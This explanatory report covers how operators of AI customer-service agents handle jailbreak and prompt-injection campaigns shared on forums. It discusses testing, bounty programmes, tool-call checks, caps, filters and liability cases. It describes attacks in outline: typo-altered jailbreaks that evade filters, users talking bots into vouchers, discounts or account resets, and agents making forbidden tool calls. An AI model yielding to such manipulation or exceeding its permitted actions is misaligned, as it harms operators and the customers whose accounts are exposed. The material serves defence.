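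Next, staff try the method on a test copy of the agent that has the same model, instructions, tools and filters but no access to real money. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the method doesn't work. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports on a method from the security company Mindgard, whose researchers supplied a video of it working. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and Grok's developer didn't respond. Both results could be genuine, since a model's replies vary.

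If a method works one time in ten, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A tester needs 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n. After a hundred failures, the rate is probably below 3%, but that could still mean up to 300 successes if 10,000 people each try once.

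A method from an old post may fail on today's agent because an update fixed the flaw. Staff should also try it on the version that was running when the post appeared. If it works there, the flaw has since been fixed, but the shop may still have undiscovered losses from before the update.

The log search should start with the outcome, such as two vouchers on one order, and then look for the wording in the post. It should go back well before the date of the post, because the quiet phase came first. The abuse began no later than the earliest match.

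The operator can easily count the people involved when each abuse leaves a distinctive record, such as a second voucher. Free computing leaves no such record, but the operator can estimate the number of abusers with capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search for the method's wording finds 300 accounts, a search for chats without a matching page visit finds 200, and 120 accounts appear in both. The second search found 120 of the first 300, or 40%. If its 200 accounts are also 40% of all the abusers, the total is 500.

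The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that reviewers have removed innocent accounts from both lists. People who run the same program may well share both the wording and the missing page visit, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of 500 too low. The estimate is also of accounts rather than people, and one person may have several accounts.

### What AI developers say they do

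The large developers describe similar work on a bigger scale. Anthropic said in a 2025 report that it pays outside firms to watch public forums, black markets and other sources for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. It also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to answer any forbidden question.

People can also report jailbreaks they merely come across. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company has since May 2025 accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, provided the jailbreaks draw out information related to biological threats. One aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to have a single central channel for publicly available jailbreaks.

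Paying for reports doesn't prevent public disputes. ValueTheMarkets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* describes claims from June 2026 that people had broken the new model's safeguards. Anthropic denied the claims but gave no detailed technical rebuttal. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak, but a narrower one could still exist.

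OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in March. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks another person's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting the model to use rude language, are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms. The 50% threshold helps reviewers avoid many flukes, but it would be too high for abuse by an operator's own customers, since a crowd can do damage with a method that usually fails.

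AI developers also tell one another about flaws. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). By February 2026 the forum had set up procedures for sharing, which cover jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *Progress Update*). The sharing focuses on public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A trick for getting vouchers out of an agent is unlikely to qualify, and a shop that rents its agent is not part of the arrangement.

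### Why reports often have no clear recipient

The customer who discovers the double-voucher trick sees only a chat window, so she can't tell whether the fault lies with the shop, its vendor or the developer of the model. Any of them might tell her to contact another. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers say that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A shop's customer usually knows only how she reached the model and where she was.

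Specialists also have trouble reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know developers' reporting channels existed. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, for example, directs users to an email address for jailbreaks and similar concerns, while the company runs its bounty programmes through the platform HackerOne.

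The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Recipients rarely pass a report on, so a person whose method works on five developers' models may have to fill in five forms. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only two of the forms include that question.

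Even a report that reaches the right company may fall outside its rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those that did were much readier to accept some kinds of flaw than others:

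| Kind of flaw | Companies that accept reports | Companies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

In the policies Piao and colleagues reviewed, companies give some reasonable grounds for excluding certain reports. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excludes problems that people can't reproduce consistently. But even if a jailbreak does little harm in one user's session, the harm grows when thousands of users copy it. Some companies also exclude off-topic chatbot answers, so a person who reported that a bot was giving away free computing, as Chipotle's did, might get no reply.

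These figures exclude companies that only install a chatbot on their website, as many operators of customer-facing agents do. Restaurants and car dealers are probably less likely than AI companies to have a reporting channel. People who find flaws may also fear legal trouble. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% offer some protection to people who report in good faith, compared with 18% of other policies.

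Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to solve some of these problems. The person who found the flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are compulsory. The finder can then download the report or send it simultaneously to the developers, security agencies and incident databases they choose.

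Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had found themselves, but no one has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form isn't meant for sending reports to individual shops, so the voucher customer would still need a contact address on the shop's website and somebody there to read her report.

### Reddit closes its jailbreak forum

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its main forum for jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had more than 229,000 members, up from about 141,000 in May, and that Reddit had given no warning. The notice that replaced the forum cited only Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site.

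Reddit's reasons for banning the forum are unclear. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a user of the forum who posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another who supplied a fake image. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that the thread had become a place to exchange ways to make Google's Gemini do this. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED asked about them. The incident may have contributed to the ban, but Reddit cited its rule on intimate images for the removal and a different rule for the ban.

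Closing a large forum should slow the copying of jailbreak methods, because casual readers no longer come across them in their feeds or see strangers reporting success. The nearest evidence is from hate speech. In August 2020, Reddit said that 18% fewer users were posting hateful content after it banned nearly 7,000 forums (The Verge, *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*). The figure is Reddit's own and doesn't show how many people carried on elsewhere. The comparison is also limited because thousands of people can use a working jailbreak from a single surviving copy.

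RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* argues that the ban hides weaknesses without fixing them and pushes experiments to places that are harder to watch. It offers no data, but the concern is reasonable because members of some Discord servers had already asked one another to keep prompts off public sites. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users", but named no server and gave no numbers. Nobody seems to have published figures on where the members went or how many lost interest.

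Much of the sharing never depended on this forum. In the collection that Gasmi and colleagues made in early 2025, 43% of the prompts came from Discord and 31% from Reddit, and the three Reddit forums they list are general ones about AI, not r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The ban probably reduced casual copying of jailbreaks for general chatbots somewhat, but it also removed a convenient place for developers to look.

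The voucher shop's customers use a deals forum to swap ways of exploiting its AI agent. The shop could ask the moderators to remove a post that shares a method, which would probably slow the copying for a few hours. It should save the whole thread first, because the dates and replies may help it work out when the abuse began.

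## How operators stop a campaign and who bears the loss

Once the voucher shop has confirmed that the forum's method works, the size of its loss depends on two numbers:

loss = number of uses before shutdown × loss per use

In the worked example of the double-voucher campaign, 10,700 people had used the method after 12 hours. The shop had lost £10 to each of them, or £107,000 in total. Most protective measures reduce the number of uses, and a few reduce the loss from each use. Nearly all of them also burden honest customers in some way.

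| Measure | What it reduces | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the voucher function | Uses, to almost none | Very little, if the check is right |
| Cap per account | Repeated uses by one person | A wait for anyone with several late parcels |
| Hourly cap across all accounts | Uses per hour | A wait when many parcels are late at once |
| Human approval | Uses | A wait, longest at night |
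| Maximum value or quantity | Loss per use | A call to staff about unusually large claims |
| Delay before a voucher works | Loss per use | No voucher to spend that day |
| Removing the voucher function | Uses, to none | No automatic vouchers |
| Switching the agent off | Uses, to none | No automatic help with anything |
| Blocking a wording | Some uses | Refusals for people who write something similar |

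### Checks in ordinary code

The shop's best protection is a few lines of code in the voucher function. The code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the parcel was late and that the shop hasn't already issued a voucher for it. It also takes the voucher amount from a price list instead of from the model.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checks work across a whole company policy. The researchers rewrote the policy as 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and built a program that checks every tool call against them before it runs. The program takes its facts from the company's records, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. If information is missing, the program blocks the call.

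Five of Alibaba's Qwen models handled simulated requests to a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Without a program to check their calls against the rules, they made at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the program, no forbidden call went through. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the program and 70.9% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. Task completion fell significantly, to 68.9%, when the program refused calls without giving the agent a reason. Operators should therefore have the program return the rule that the agent broke, so that the agent can ask the customer for whatever is missing.

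Checks like these add no noticeable delay. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a similar system took a median of 0.72 milliseconds to authorise a call while 32 agents were working at once. But a check protects only if it is coded correctly, and Meta's email check was not.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the voucher shop's agent could do only what the customer it was chatting with could do on the website.

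Some rules concern the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance before booking a flight, and a check on the tool call alone can't enforce them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that reads the dialogue before each action. It blocked about half as many calls as guards given only the call's details, while catching most violations. But the design assumes customers are honest, and one with a convincing story may persuade the second model too, as the journalists persuaded the supervisor of their vending machine. Rules about money and identity should therefore be enforced in code.

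### Caps, approvals and delays

A cap on each account stops one person from claiming fifty vouchers, but it does less when many people take part. Among the confirmed Grok cases from February and March 2026, 839 users accounted for 1,526 images. A limit of one image per user would still have allowed 839 images, a reduction of 45%.

A cap across all accounts limits the loss however many people join in. The voucher shop normally issues 40 vouchers a day, so it could allow 20 an hour and rarely inconvenience anyone. Even if abusers used the whole allowance for 24 hours, they would cost the shop £4,800, compared with £820,000 without the cap. But honest customers would compete with abusers for the same 20 vouchers. At the height of the campaign, about 7,500 people an hour would be asking for one, so a customer with a genuine claim would almost never succeed. The shop should queue requests above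 the cap for staff instead of refusing them, and treat the first queued request as an alarm.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending an Instagram password reset to a new address. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for actions including changes to access permissions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses when an agent tries to use a sensitive tool and continues only after somebody approves. An operator can also set the software to approve automatically, but this removes the human check against abuse.

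If an employee takes a minute to review each voucher request, forty requests a day take 40 minutes. At 7,500 requests an hour, the shop would need 125 people to keep up. With fewer staff, most requests wait in the queue, which limits how many vouchers the shop issues as long as tired staff don't start approving everything.

A delay gives the operator time to undo the abuse, though it doesn't reduce the number of times the flaw is used. If vouchers became valid a day after issue, the shop could cancel most of the fraudulent ones before anyone spent them. Account recovery could also include a day's wait and a warning to the address on file, which would have given many Instagram owners a chance to object. People who really had lost their accounts would also have waited another day, so the operator has to weigh that wait against the damage from a wrong reset.

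### Removing a tool or switching off

During a campaign, the shop can switch off the voucher function and leave the rest of the agent running. About forty honest customers a day would have to ask a human for their vouchers, but everyone else could still track their parcels. Switching off the whole agent makes sense if the operator doesn't know which tool the abusers are using, or if the agent has no tools and the abuse consists of the text it writes.

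Sankar and colleagues' results indicate how much customers lose when an operator removes too many tools. In a second set of tests, which included deliberate attacks, limiting agents to looking up records cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of honest tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms tests, where honest customers rarely needed a change to their records, agents still completed about 75% of tasks, and the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An operator that knows which tools its honest customers use can estimate this loss before an emergency.

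Rewording the agent's instructions may reduce abuse, but it leaves the agent able to take the same actions. Many operators will be tempted to do this instead, because it takes a minute and leaves every feature working. In IBM's simulated shop, GPT-4o broke an explicit rule about authentication in 2.5% of conversations. If 10,000 forum readers each tried once against an agent with that failure rate, about 250 would succeed.

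In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said Quinn had confused what the customer still owed on his loan with what the car was worth. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that only human employees will now present such offers. Customers will wait longer for a price, but they can't prompt Quinn into making an offer the dealership has to honour, unless the chatbot names a figure despite the new rule.

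That exception matters because removing an agent's tools doesn't control what it writes. In the customer service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that did harm through the reply itself succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checks in place, compared with 41.0% without them. The British shop's chatbot couldn't create a discount, but the shop's owner still faced a customer who expected one.

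### Why blocking the published wording often fails

An operator can copy the wording from the forum into a filter within minutes, but this may achieve little. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts from 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major families worked more than two thirds of the time on average in the March and June versions, but only 10.3% of the time in the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak prompt, which suggests that OpenAI was blocking the prompts themselves.

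Shen and colleagues then made small changes to the prompts, mostly random typos:

| Change to the prompt | Average success rate | Success rate of the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |

The average fell again at 10%, perhaps because heavy damage made some prompts hard to follow. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten altered versions to beat the original prompt's success rate. The numbers would probably differ for a 2026 model, but a forum still needs only one member to find a new wording that gets through.

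Blocking can still slow the campaign for a few hours while a programmer repairs the function, because most people who copy a method paste it unchanged. But the number of alerts may also fall, leading the operator to conclude too early that the problem is over.

### Filters that learn from a few examples

A filter can cover more than the published wording if it learns from variations of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six kinds of jailbreak:

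1. The defender obtains one successful example of each kind.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The defender trains a small model on the imitations and on harmless messages, so that it learns to tell them apart.
4. The small model then screens every incoming message.

The filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It also reduced the success rate of variants it hadn't seen, such as the same trick in Morse code instead of a simple cipher, more than 15-fold. It refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks got through, compared with about 1.3% with them. Filters that matched patterns of characters also did well on familiar attacks, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the variants.

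Peng and colleagues think this approach suits abuse in which each success does little harm, because the defender has to see an attack before learning to block it. An operator could tolerate losing a few £10 vouchers while training the filter, but not losing a few people's Instagram accounts. The attackers in the tests also didn't adapt to the new filter, whereas members of a forum would.

If operators used such a filter against the double-voucher trick, it would also block honest complaints about late parcels, so rapid response works best on requests that no honest customer would make.

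The strongest filters now in use also refuse some conversations and require extra computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut refusals to 0.05% of real traffic. A check that uses very little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions, although experts had broken an earlier version with the help of automated tools.

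Those filters screen for information about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, which is dangerous no matter who asks for it. But an honest refund request and a fraudulent one can use the same words.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, come closer to what an operator needs when people use its bot for free computing. They found that a model's internal activity differs when a request falls outside the bot's purpose, even if the attacker gets the model to comply. They built a detector from about 30 pairs of permitted and forbidden questions, and it missed fewer than 1% of attacks. The detector needs access to the model's internal activity, so an operator that rents a closed model from a developer can't install it.

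Operators who buy a ready-made detector should test it on their own traffic first. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen of them on harmless data from simulated customer service tools, and they wrongly flagged between 0% and 93% of it. On another set of harmless data, one detector gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a changed password. The same detector had caught 95% of the attacks in a well-known test but 2% in a more realistic one. Liu examined attacks hidden in the data that tools return, so the results for customers' own messages could differ.

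### Cleaning up

After the shutdown, the shop has to find every order with two vouchers, including those from before the forum post. It can cancel the unspent vouchers immediately. Recovering the value of spent ones is worthwhile only if each loss is large, as it was at the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia. Pursuing thousands of people for £10 each would cost the shop more than it recovered, so it will probably absorb that loss and perhaps close the accounts that claimed the most.

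Some people on the list will be innocent. The customer who discovered the trick got her first extra voucher because her connection failed. If the shop bans everyone automatically, it will lose good customers, so it should let banned customers appeal to a human.

When the victims are other customers, the operator has to tell them what happened and how to undo it, through a channel the thief doesn't control. After an account takeover, that means the address on file before the first suspicious change. The operator should also cut off any access the thief still has, as Meta did, even if this inconveniences the account owners.

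The effect of a public statement on further attempts depends mainly on whether people can still exploit the flaw, though no one seems to have measured it. A statement made before the fix shows more people that the method works, while one made afterwards can discourage them from trying. An operator can therefore warn victims privately at once, fix the flaw, and then announce that the method no longer works, without describing it. Staying silent helps little if the story is already in the news. The operator should also check that the fix is complete, because people will test the claim.

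### When an honest customer relies on the bot

The operator usually bears the loss from a campaign first, and may recover some of the money from users or its vendor, depending on its contracts with them. The best-known case on whether an operator must also honour what its bot promised is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

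Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Under Canadian law, the customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

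The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02. That is a small sum for an airline, but the loss formula applies to honest customers too. If a thousand passengers had relied on the same answer, the damages alone could have reached about C$650,000.

The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it didn't come from a court. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so another company might defend itself better. But the decision's central point, that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, is hardly controversial.

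An operator may also pay because refusing would look bad. BMW Toronto withdrew Quinn's offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC asked questions. Reinstating it cost about C$7,000, and no court had to decide whether the offer was binding.

### When the customer manipulated the bot

A customer who tricks a bot into making a promise has a much weaker claim, because reliance has to be reasonable and the customer can hardly say they trusted a promise they got by trickery.

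They could argue instead that the bot made a binding deal. Under the rules on apparent authority, an agent who exceeds instructions can still bind a business if the business led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent had the power to act. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply these rules to chatbots, since companies present them as official channels and customers can't see their instructions. In her view, a standard disclaimer shouldn't be enough to keep a company from being bound. But the rules don't protect people who know, or ought to know, that the agent lacks authority.

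The law on mistakes gives the operator another defence. In January 2003, an employee's error led a Singapore website to offer commercial laser printers for S$66 each, roughly a fiftieth of their value. News of the price spread online, and 784 people ordered more than 4,000 printers before the company noticed. Six friends who had ordered 1,606 of them sued when the company refused to deliver. The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004) records that they had looked up the market price before ordering.

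The friends lost their case and then their appeal, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). The seller's other defences failed, so the outcome depended entirely on its mistake about the price. According to LawTeacher's *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall*, the contract was void because the buyers must have known that such an "absurdly low" price was an error. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision, but it is the closest precedent for a campaign, in which many people read about an operator's error and hurry to use it.

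In the British discount case, these rules favour the shop's owner. The customer had spent an hour working on the bot, and the shop's system had rejected the code, so he would struggle to show that he thought the discount was genuine. A claim for misrepresentation would also gain him little, because damages normally put people back where they were before the false statement, and the owner had already refunded his deposit. The owner's position would be weaker if the bot had offered 25% unprompted, since shops often give discounts of that size.

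The one-dollar Chevrolet is an easier case. Chris Bakke had instructed the bot to agree with whatever he said, and nobody sells a new Tahoe for a dollar. Colin Fraser, also at Watsonville, got only about 7% off the price of a used car, not counting a resort weekend. A reasonable buyer might believe in a discount of that size, but Fraser's difficulty would be that he posed as the dealership's manager to get it.

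### Fraud and computer misuse

A customer who can't hold a company to its bot's promise has not necessarily committed a crime. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false statement in order to gain something or cause a loss. The act covers statements submitted to a machine, so a customer who invents a late parcel to get a voucher risks committing fraud even if no human supervises the bot. The British customer's flattery about percentages may have contained no false statement, and Fraser apparently wanted a funny screenshot rather than a cheap car.

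Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits knowingly gaining unauthorised access to programs or data, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does much the same in the United States. A thief who uses a reset link to enter a stranger's Instagram account does what both laws prohibit, even though the link came from Meta. A hacking charge is much harder to sustain against a customer who asks a public chatbot for a second voucher, because anyone may use the chatbot that way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people don't break the American law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain.

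Software such as ChipotlAI Max falls between those cases, because it reached a public bot by a route the company hadn't offered. People who publish a method may run a separate risk, because under Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 it can be a crime to encourage an offence if they intend or expect others to commit it.

No court seems to have ruled on a customer who deliberately talked a company's AI agent into a concession, so it is unsettled whether a prompt injection can count as unauthorised access when the attacker uses only the public chat window. If someone copied three lines from a forum where hundreds of strangers reported that the shop was honouring the vouchers, a court would also have to decide what that person knew.
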